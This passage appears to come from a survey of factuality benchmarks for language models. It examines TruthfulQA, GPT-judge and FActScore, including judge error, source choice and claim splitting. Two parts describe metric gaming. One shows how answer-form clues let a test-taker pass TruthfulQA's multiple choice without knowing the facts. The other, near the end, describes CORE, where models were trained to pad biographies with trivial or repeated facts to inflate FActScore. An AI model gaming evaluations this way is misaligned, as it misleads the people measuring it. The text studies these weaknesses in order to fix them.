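The filtering exaggerated the drop in truthfulness at the largest model sizes. On the unfiltered questions, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. The smallest model scored higher partly because it gave more uninformative answers. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 14.2 to 18.2 per cent, while the share that were informative but false rose from about 58 to 79 per cent.

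Inverse scaling, in which larger models score worse, no longer holds on TruthfulQA. The trend had already begun to reverse, though slowly, in the newer models that Lin and colleagues covered in an appendix. By simple extrapolation, InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model trained on human preferences, would have needed 10²⁰ parameters to reach 48 per cent on multiple choice. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress than that, and they were right. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found that larger models were generally more truthful than smaller ones in the same family. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that even base models now seem to improve with size, although they are less sure that this holds for written answers.

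### GPT-judge and its replacements

To avoid paying for human raters, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, which they called GPT-judge, to label answers true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 human-labelled model answers. To see whether it worked on unfamiliar models, they left one model family out of the training data and tested it on that family's answers.

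The headline accuracy is 90 to 96 per cent, but accuracy is easy to achieve when nearly all the answers deserve the same label. A program that marks everything false would be right 79.6 per cent of the time on GPT-3-175B's default answers. The table compares GPT-judge with programs that give every answer the same label:

| Source of the answers | GPT-judge | Mark all false | Mark all true |
|---|---|---|---|
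| GPT-3-175B, default prompt | 96.2% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3-175B, helpful prompt | 95.1% | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3-175B, harmful prompt | 93.6% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3-175B, long-form prompt | 79.8% | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Human participant | 89.5% | 6% | 94% |

GPT-judge is most impressive on the helpful prompt, where a program that marks every answer true and one that marks every answer false both score below 60 per cent. On the human's answers, it did worse than the program that marks everything true. On the long-form prompt, which asked for answers in the style of a blog post, it misjudged one in five. Its accuracy was below 90 per cent for nine of the 19 combinations of model and prompt.

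GPT-judge's training data contained few long answers, and it often misclassified answers with jokes, qualifications or extra detail. For example, it marked as false an answer that named the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in Loch Ness, added "I'm kidding", and then said Atlantic salmon. This seriously limits its use today, because chatbots tend to write longer answers than GPT-3 did, and most of a good chatbot's answers are true.

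GPT-judge, TruthfulQA's automated metric, was more reliable for average scores than for individual answers. It rated GPT-3-175B with the helpful prompt 57.2 per cent truthful, compared with 58.1 per cent from human raters, and it ranked the models within each family correctly. On the long-form prompt, it overestimated truthfulness by almost five percentage points.

The original GPT-judge is no longer available because OpenAI had withdrawn its underlying model, Curie, by February 2024. Ai2's *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B* is an open replacement built on Meta's Llama 2. Ai2 intends it only for TruthfulQA's questions and warns that it may fail on others.

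Calvo Figueras and colleagues compared this judge with human labels on 400 answers in each language. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 in English but only 0.20 in Basque. They also trained their own judge from Google's Gemma 2 9B, using English and machine-translated examples, and its kappa was 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque. In English, both judges matched the human labels much better than MC2 did. These kappas are more informative than GPT-judge's raw accuracy.

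### Guessing the answer from its form

In the multiple-choice versions, the options can also reveal the answer. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. In other questions, the correct answer is the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, estimated that a simple procedure using these tricks could answer 79.6 per cent of questions correctly without seeing them. A working version got about two thirds right.

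In response, Evans and colleagues released a version with two options per question: a correct answer and an incorrect one that expresses the misconception, matched in length and format where possible. They found that models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, and that nearly all models did better on the new one. They concluded that models had probably not been exploiting the tricks much. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, since random guessing gets 50 per cent with two options and less than half that with five or six. The correlation would also appear if the models that know most are the best at exploiting the options.

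The new version also contained clues to the correct answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it got 83 per cent right. Some of that could be real knowledge, since "Vampires are not real" is recognisably true whatever the question was.

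*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by using a classifier with no knowledge of the world. Its only inputs are six features of an answer's form: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, their average length and how often they repeat. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Negation was the main clue. A quarter of the true answers open with one, compared with 6 per cent of the false answers, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. In FEVER, negation is instead associated with false claims, so a checker that had learned FEVER's pattern would tend to reject TruthfulQA's correct answers.

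Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. On the remaining 476 of 790 pairs, their classifier was right only 52.2 per cent of the time. The smaller set ranked 14 open models in nearly the same order as the full one (a Spearman correlation of 0.915). But because "nothing happens" is often the right response to a superstition, the cleaning removed 16 of the 22 superstition questions. It also removed 9 of the 10 on politics.

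A multiple-choice score well above 50 per cent is therefore not enough to establish that a model knows the facts, though this evidence does not show that any particular model reached its score by exploiting the form of the answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend letting models answer freely and having a judge model compare each reply with a reference answer, which is close to TruthfulQA's original written task.

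### Interpreting a score today

Some of the reference answers are open to dispute. Lin and colleagues asked an outsider to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, and the outsider disagreed with them on 7 per cent. Lin and colleagues also marked 6 per cent of the human participant's answers false. They attribute some of these disagreements to haste, and estimate that readers would genuinely dispute 2 to 6 per cent of their evaluations. They reworded 43 questions to make them clearer.

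Other answers can go out of date. Calvo Figueras and colleagues use a count in which 529 of the 817 questions depend on a time or place, such as what US law forbids people to do to a flag. Models did much better on the other 288, where some scored close to 90 per cent. A model could therefore lose marks for an answer that reflects a change in the law, or for having little information about the United States.

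These problems matter more now that scores are high and close together. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) reports scores of 81.88 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, 79.90 for its much smaller Qwen3.5-35B and 79.68 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With about 800 questions, a score near 80 per cent has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. The differences between these three models are too small to rank them, even if every reference answer is correct.

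Models' training data may also include the test. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, and deleting exact copies from the training data does not solve the problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answer. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on data that included some TruthfulQA items with clean versions trained without them. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a commercial model because they have no clean version of it.

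Even an uncontaminated score reflects both background knowledge and what *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* calls a "truthful orientation", roughly a tendency to give the true answer over the popular one. The most capable models now often score highest, and in January 2025 the best of those tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level on the two-option version. If every developer trained its models to prefer the truth, the remaining differences would mostly reflect knowledge. Base models score well below chat models that do equally well on general capability tests, which is some evidence that orientation still affects scores. Comparing a base model with its chat version is therefore a better test of truthfulness than ranking chat models from different developers.

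## FActScore and the share of supported facts

FActScore judges each atomic fact separately because a long answer, such as a biography, usually mixes truth and error. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT write biographies, about 40 per cent of the individual sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. TruthfulQA gives each answer one verdict, which suits answers of a sentence or two.

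### The formula and its assumptions

For one answer *y*,

*f*(*y*) = number of atomic facts in *y* that the knowledge source supports / number of atomic facts in *y*.

A subject model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answered. Each answer has the same weight, however long it is. If a model writes one answer with 9 of 10 facts supported and another with 20 of 40, its FActScore is 70 per cent, although only 58 per cent of its 50 facts are supported.

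Min and colleagues name three assumptions behind the formula:

- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
- Every fact is equally important.
- The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

FActScore uses biographies and Wikipedia because this combination comes reasonably close to meeting the first and third assumptions. The second, that all facts are equally important, is a simplification for almost any text. If the model had called Ellison a dentist, the mistake would have lowered the score by as much as a wrong birth year.

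### From an answer to a score

The automatic version has five steps:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences.
2. A language model splits each sentence into atomic facts. Min and colleagues used InstructGPT, though researchers dispute how finely to split.
3. For each fact, a search program retrieves five passages from the Wikipedia page about the person.
4. A judge model reads the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
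5. The program calculates the share of facts judged true in each answer, then averages over the answers.

Applied to the Ellison answer, with the reference page as the knowledge source, this gives:

| Sentence | Atomic facts | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Ellison was a Canadian architect born in Leeds in 1931. | She was Canadian; she was an architect; she was born in Leeds; she was born in 1931 | 4 of 4 |
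| She designed the Harbour Library, which opened in 1972. | She designed the Harbour Library; it opened in 1972 | 1 of 2 |
| She won the Northern Medal in 1980. | She won the Northern Medal; she won it in 1980 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight facts are supported, so the score is 62.5 per cent. Counting only fully supported sentences would give 1/3, because the second sentence would fail and its correct attribution of the library would not count.

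The software that Min and colleagues released would score this answer below 62.5 per cent because, by default, it lowers the score of any answer with fewer than ten facts. The formula does not include this penalty. Evaluators can turn it off, so comparing scores for short answers requires knowing whether they did.

### Contradicted and unmentioned facts

FActScore treats the wrong opening year and the invented medal alike, whereas FEVER does not. FActScore's approach is reasonable because an encyclopaedia rarely lists the prizes that someone did not win, so a rule that penalised only contradicted facts would miss many invented ones. However, a low score can reflect either errors in the answer or gaps in the source.

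Both kinds are common. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts written by PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. Thirteen of them each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven were what they call page-level contradictions, often facts that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. FEVER's annotators would probably have labeled this claim NOTENOUGHINFO.

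Evaluators can separate contradicted facts from inconclusive ones without changing the score. *It's All Training* (2026) has a judge model label each fact as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, then divides the number of supported facts by the total as usual. The Ellison answer would still score 62.5 per cent, but a reader would also see one contradicted fact and two inconclusive ones.

### Irrelevant facts and refusals

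In the human version of FActScore, annotators had a third label, "irrelevant". The table shows, in per cent, how they labelled the output of three subject models. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Subject model | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | FActScore | FActScore if irrelevant facts did not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 |
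| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 | 85.4 |

ChatGPT's score of 58.3 per cent is its supported share, 50.0 per cent, divided by the 85.8 per cent left after removing refusals. Refusals therefore don't lower a model's score, and the score does not account for what an answer leaves out. Irrelevant facts do lower the score because they stay in the denominator. This matters most for PerplexityAI, which would score about 85 per cent if they were excluded.

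Some facts are irrelevant because they depend on an earlier mistake. For example, if a biography wrongly says that an actor appeared in a show, the statement that the show was on television doesn't belong there either. Other facts are about the wrong subject, as when one model was asked about John Estes and described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained irrelevant sentences of this second kind, compared with about 1 per cent for the other two models, because PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the question.

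The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label, since the judge model answers only true or false. Searching only the person's own page gives some protection, because that page is unlikely to support facts about someone else. Methods that search the whole web lack this protection. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used one of them, VeriScore, which extracts checkable claims and looks for web evidence. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do, and VeriScore counted nearly all its claims as supported. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points for the models that wrote long answers.

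By default, Min and colleagues' FActScore package scores a refusal like any other answer. It detects refusals only if the user turns detection on or supplies a detector.

### The human study

Min and colleagues produced the scores in the table by hand so they could compare the automatic version against them. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly across five levels of fame and four regions of the world. One group of freelancers corrected the lists of atomic facts that InstructGPT had generated. Another group, all experienced fact-checkers, searched Wikipedia and labelled each fact.

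Two people labelled the same biographies for a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96 per cent of labels for InstructGPT, 90 per cent for ChatGPT and 88 per cent for PerplexityAI. If both used the three labels in the proportions shown above, the kappas are roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73, which is good agreement for this kind of work.

About 70 per cent of the disagreements concerned facts whose support was debatable, contrary to the first assumption. For example, it is debatable whether Wikipedia supports calling Gerhard Fischer an inventor, because his page is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" but someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented one. Another 5 per cent arose because Wikipedia contradicted itself, for example on whether Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009.

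The models scored much lower on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 per cent for the most famous group to 16 per cent for the rarest. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search the web. Its sentences with citations were no more likely to be supported than those without. 36.0 per cent of its supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6 per cent of its unsupported sentences.

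All three models also made more errors later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that basic details such as nationality and profession tend to come first and appear more often in training data, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. A test with only short answers would miss these errors.

Thin Wikipedia pages could also explain low scores for obscure people, since a true fact counts as unsupported if the page omits it. To test this, Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about such people and found that three were true, including the title of Hibo Wardere's memoir, which Wikipedia did not mention. That is 10 per cent, but with such a small sample the actual rate could plausibly be from 2 to 27 per cent. Even at 27 per cent, crediting the missing facts would raise ChatGPT's score from 16 per cent to only about 39, so gaps in Wikipedia are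 unlikely to explain most of the fall from 80.

### The error rate of under 2 per cent

Min and colleagues report that their automatic estimator has an error rate of less than 2 per cent. This error rate is the difference, in percentage points, between the automatic and human FActScores for the same subject model, not the share of verdicts that are wrong.

They compared several ways of judging the facts. Some used ChatGPT as the judge model, and others used a small version of Meta's LLAMA trained to follow instructions. In some versions they added a word check, which hides each word of a fact in turn and estimates how likely it is, drawing on text from Wikipedia. A fact then had to pass both the judge model and the word check. The table gives the estimated FActScore for each subject model, with the error in brackets:

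| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLAMA with retrieval and word check | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| LLAMA with retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| Tossing a coin for each fact | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |

The claim of less than 2 per cent error depends on choosing the best method separately for each subject model, because no single method achieved it for all three. LLAMA with the word check was off by 0.4 points on ChatGPT but by 9.9 on PerplexityAI. Without the check, it was nearly perfect on PerplexityAI but off by 17.1 points on ChatGPT.

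Without human scores for a new model, an evaluator can't tell which method is more accurate. These results suggest errors of up to about 7 points with ChatGPT as the judge, or 10 with LLAMA and the word check. Both methods ranked the three subject models correctly. But LLAMA with the word check reduced PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13.2 points to 2.9, so a slightly larger error could have reversed their order.

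The coin toss shows that an estimator can have a small error rate without checking any facts. On InstructGPT's output, it was only 2.4 points less accurate than ChatGPT with retrieval.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the source supports six. Two judges check them:

| | Supported facts accepted | Unsupported facts rejected | Wrong verdicts | Estimated score | Error rate |
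|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 70% | 10 points |
| Judge B | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

Judge B gets most of the facts wrong, but its three false rejections cancel its three false acceptances, so its estimated share of supported facts is exactly right. Judge A has a worse error rate, which is the gap between the estimated and true shares, because nothing offsets its one mistake.

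To measure individual verdicts, Min and colleagues also calculate F1 for the unsupported facts. This combines precision *P* (the share of the judge's rejections that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of unsupported facts that it rejects):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Judge A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 is about 0.86. Judge B has 0.25 for both, so its F1 is 0.25.

The same reversal occurred with the real judges. On ChatGPT's biographies, LLAMA with the word check had an error rate of 0.4 points and an F1 of 70.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while ChatGPT with retrieval had an error rate of 6.8 points and an F1 of 80.2. Rejecting every fact would have given an F1 of 58.3. ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected, while LLAMA's mistakes were more evenly balanced. An editor who wants to find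 the errors in a biography should prefer the judge with the higher F1, even if its average is further off.

A little algebra shows why cancellation is unreliable. Let *s* be the true share of supported facts, *a* the share of supported facts that a judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported facts that it accepts. Then

estimated score = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*).

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the estimate is correct when *s* is 60 per cent. But a model with a true score of 80 per cent gets 70, and one with a true score of 40 per cent gets 50. The judge halves the gap between them even though *a* and *b* are the same for both models. With real judges, *a* and *b* also vary with the subject model, but even when they don't, a low error rate on one model doesn't guarantee a low error rate on a better or worse one.

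Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by ChatGPT with retrieval, and in 21 of them the five retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. Replacing the search program with either of two others made almost no difference. Checking that an actor was not in a film, for example, can require reading a whole page, and human annotators could also follow links to other pages. *It's All Training* gives its judge model the article's text instead of a few retrieved passages, which should avoid some of these mistakes but not those where the evidence is on another page.

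### How the judge model changes the score

Even the two judges that Min and colleagues recommend give very different scores. GPT-4's biographies get 73.1 per cent from ChatGPT with retrieval and 59.9 per cent from LLAMA with the word check. ChatGPT's biographies get 71.6 per cent from the first judge and 60.4 per cent from the second, so the judges also disagree about which subject model is best. Yet across 12 subject models, the two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.99. Correlation ignores any constant difference between the judges' scores, and it can be very high when the models range from poor to good, even if the order at the top is uncertain.

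The original setup has also become hard to reproduce. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), which used a variant of FActScore, reports that the GPT-3.5 model it relied on to extract facts became obsolete in January 2024. Its results held with ChatGPT as the replacement. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, add that the original LLAMA weights are no longer easy to obtain. They rebuilt the program to work with openly available models and tested four of them as judges on the original human-labelled facts:

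| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |

The same PerplexityAI biographies score anywhere from 52.6 to 82.4 per cent, depending on the judge. All four judges rank the subject models correctly but understate the gap between the best and the worst, as expected from the algebra when judges make mistakes in both directions. Qwen's average for InstructGPT is almost exactly right, while its average for PerplexityAI is nearly 19 percentage points too low.

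Lage and Ostermann recommend using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to judge the facts. With this combination, GPT-4's score falls to 50.1 per cent, 23 points below its score with ChatGPT as the judge. The ten subject models rank in the same order as with ChatGPT, and the correlation is again above 0.99. Different versions of FActScore can therefore produce similar rankings, but comparing one model's score from one version with another model's score from a different version is a poor way to tell which model is more factual.

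### How the source changes the score

The original package checks facts against a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023 unless the user supplies another source. A biography that correctly mentions a prize won in 2025 would score lower for it. Using a newer copy avoids this problem, but the scores are then not strictly comparable with older ones.

Amatya and colleagues tested a larger change in the source used to check claims. They took biographies by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and five versions of it trained to be more factual, extracted the claims with VeriScore, and checked them separately against web search results and the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. The original model's precision was 35.1 per cent with web search and 14.0 per cent with Wikipedia. The ranking also changed. Two of the trained versions, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the original model with web search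 and above it with Wikipedia, although only FactGRPO's advantage with Wikipedia was statistically significant.

Amatya and colleagues' figures imply that the web supported roughly a third of the original model's claims that Wikipedia did not. That is well above the 10 per cent in Min and colleagues' check, but the figures are not directly comparable. Min and colleagues had people search all of Wikipedia before calling a fact unsupported, whereas Amatya and colleagues used an automatic search of one article. Two annotators who reviewed a sample confirmed only 78 per cent of the automatic "unsupported" verdicts based on Wikipedia, so part of that third comes from evidence in Wikipedia that the search or the judge missed.

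Choosing a source is harder for languages other than English. *Multi-FAct* (2024) pointed out that Wikipedia articles in these languages are usually less comprehensive, and found that the error in the estimated score depended on the article's length. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) used English Wikipedia to check biographies in every language. This holds every language to the same standard, but it would penalise a true fact that appears only in, say, the Basque article.

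### Beyond biographies

Min and colleagues also tested FActScore on one kind of text other than biographies. They asked ChatGPT to summarise ten papers on language processing and checked the summaries against a collection of papers from the field. The automatic score was 73.6 per cent and the human score was 66.2 per cent. The 7.4-point error is similar to ChatGPT's errors when judging biographies, but ten prompts are too few to establish that the method works in a new domain.

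Medical advice is a harder test, because much of it is not a list of facts. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, used 300 answers that doctors had given to patients on Reddit and that a language model had then expanded. They split the answers with FActScore's method and checked the resulting statements in four ways:

| How they checked the statements | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from its own knowledge | 32.0% |
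| Retrieved medical literature | 45.3% |
| The doctor's original answer | 80.9% |
| OpenBioLLM, a medical model, from its own knowledge | 84.3% |

Much of this spread comes from statements that no source could confirm or refute, such as "I spoke to your doctor". In three answers that Huang and colleagues examined by hand, only 14 of the 75 statements were valid claims. GPT-4o tended to reject the invalid ones, while OpenBioLLM tended to accept them. The scores still ranged from 63.0 to 95.1 per cent when Huang and colleagues used a splitting method designed for medical answers.

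The four checks also measure different properties. Comparing an expanded answer with the doctor's original answer measures faithfulness to the doctor, so a mistake in the doctor's advice would count as supported. A check against the medical literature could catch that mistake, but it would reject sound advice whenever the search failed to find the right passage.

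## What counts as one fact, and what precision leaves out

FActScore divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts, so it depends on what counts as a single fact. Its rule of one piece of information per fact doesn't specify how much a piece can contain. When Min and colleagues' annotators corrected InstructGPT's lists of facts, they split facts in 18 per cent of cases and merged them in 34 per cent.

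### How finely to split

Earlier, the first sentence about Ellison yielded four facts: her nationality, profession, birthplace and birth year. Someone else could reasonably take two facts from it (she was a Canadian architect; she was born in Leeds in 1931), or five, by adding "she was born". The choice changes the score of the whole answer:

| How the answer is split | Supported facts | All facts | Score |
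|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts from the first sentence | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Four facts from the first sentence | 5 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Five facts from the first sentence | 6 | 9 | 66.7% |
| Four facts from the first sentence, and the medal and its year as one fact | 5 | 7 | 71.4% |

Splitting the accurate parts more finely raises the score, and splitting the inaccurate parts more finely lowers it.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, using biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models. They split the same texts into statements in six ways and got different FActScores. To assess each way of splitting, they counted how many of the resulting statements the original sentences supported. The average per biography ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and was about 32 for FActScore's own method. The highest average came from a prompt based on Bertrand Russell's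 logical atomism, in which each statement gives one thing a property or relates two things. This method also gave a lower FActScore than most of the others.

Wanner and colleagues would trust the FActScore from the method with the highest count, provided its splits also look good on inspection. I think the inspection matters more, because a method can raise its count by restating the same claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives an example from another method, which lists as separate facts that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one mistake would produce three unsupported facts.

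Splitting can also introduce errors that the subject model never made. For example, a method based on grammatical analysis produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's degrees. Wanner and colleagues recommend a simple precaution, which is to discard any statement that the original sentence doesn't support.

Even a single program can split the same text into different claims from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that fixed splitting rules work poorly when some claims contain many more facts than others, and proposes adapting the splitting to each claim.

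### Facts that need their context

"It opened in 1972" can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to. Rewriting a statement so that it makes sense alone is called decontextualisation, and *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists independence from context as a property atomic claims should have. FActScore has no decontextualisation step. Song and colleagues found that it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The pronoun does little harm when the program searches only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, but it would be a serious problem in a web search.

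SAFE, a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, adds two steps to FActScore's splitting. A language model replaces vague references with names, then removes claims irrelevant to the question. SAFE checks the rest with Google Search. Song and colleagues say that the extra steps are slow and costly, taking 35 minutes for 100 claims when GPT-4 processed them one after another, and that the relevance step removes some claims worth checking. Their method, VeriScore, instead shows the extracting model up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so that it can write self-contained claims the first time.

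Some sentences lose part of their meaning however carefully a program splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without testing whether the victory strengthened the reputation. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* gives a more extreme case. A model that wrote that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain would still get full marks if the program checked only those two facts, since both are true.

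### Opinions and other claims that a search can't settle

Biographies consist mostly of checkable statements, but other kinds of writing include jokes, advice and personal stories. SAFE extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV" as a claim to check. FActScore also extracts everything, and any statement that no source could confirm lowers the score.

VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. When Song and colleagues applied this rule to text by GPT-4, they got 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from short stories. Three annotators also compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93 per cent of their judgements. This comparison favours VeriScore, though, because the annotators were choosing the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues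 had left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money. That step might have removed some of the unverifiable content.

A search may fail to settle a claim that is verifiable in principle. Song and colleagues' annotators read up to ten search results for each of 320 claims and found 55 per cent of the claims supported. The results contradicted only nine of the other 144 and were inconclusive for the rest. One inconclusive claim was about Japanese people seeing stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and no result mentioned both the tigers and the era. VeriScore counts contradicted and inconclusive claims alike as unsupported, so most of the claims it penalises have not been shown to be false.

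### True facts that make a false biography

Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. The model's biography describes a person who never existed, but its FActScore is 100 per cent because every fact in it is true of one man or the other.

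*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* proposes a variant called D-FActScore to catch this. The metric groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. An answer that clearly describes two Dick Hanleys can still get full marks, because each has his own group.

The test used names that several people on Wikipedia share. Each model received five passages about a name, which could concern different people, and wrote a biography from them. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies per model:

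| Subject model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama beats Tulu on FActScore but loses to it on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which FActScore rewards, but worse at distinguishing people who share a name. The names were deliberately ambiguous, so the score gaps don't show how often models merge people in ordinary use. But a model could mix up people this way whenever it writes from search results about a common name.

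The automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models correctly but gave Llama a score of 86.4, eight points too high. Grouping facts by person also doesn't help with the Mount Fuji sentence, where the false part is the causal claim made with "because".

### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

Evidence is mixed on whether splitting a claim into smaller facts produces better verdicts. In *MiniCheck* (2024), a program split each claim, typically into two to four facts, and accepted the claim only if a document supported all of them. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance. Some smaller specialised checkers did better and others worse, and checking cost two to four times as much.

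One likely reason is that errors accumulate. If a checker judges each of a claim's four facts correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept a fully supported claim only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴).

The effect of splitting a claim also depends on the evidence supplied for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset, PHEMEPlus, when each part had its own matching evidence. When the whole claim's evidence was repeated for every part, splitting made a negligible difference on PHEMEPlus and lowered F1 by almost 7 points on another dataset, MMM-Fact.

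Studies of claims about numbers disagree on whether splitting the claims helps. It helped considerably in *QuanTemp* (2024), although some programs split too much and others too little. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it made the verdicts worse because some sub-questions were about side issues and distracted the model. The models in the later study also made several attempts at each claim, which already led them to consider its different aspects, so splitting added less.

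Leaving a claim unsplit also has a risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker often accepted a claim with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them. For example, a checker could easily accept "She designed the Harbour Library, which opened in 1972" after confirming only the opening date.

These studies mostly test whether splitting a claim leads to a better verdict on the whole claim. FActScore doesn't combine the facts into a verdict on the whole claim. It splits sentences because many are only partly true, and that reason still holds when splitting doesn't make the checker more accurate.

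### Padding an answer with easy facts

Because every fact has equal weight, a model can raise its score by adding facts that are almost certain to be true. Adding four statements such as "Ellison was a person" and "Ellison had a profession" to the Ellison answer raises its score from 5/8 to 9/12, or 75 per cent, even though the answer still contains the wrong date and the invented medal.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can learn to do this. They trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts. They then scored the results with FActScore alone and with their remedy, Core:

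| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

On FActScore alone, GPT-2 writing trivia scores 28 points higher than Mistral writing normally. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

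Core works between the splitting and the checking, and selects which facts to check. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if it selects fact *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of that fact. Core chooses the set that maximises

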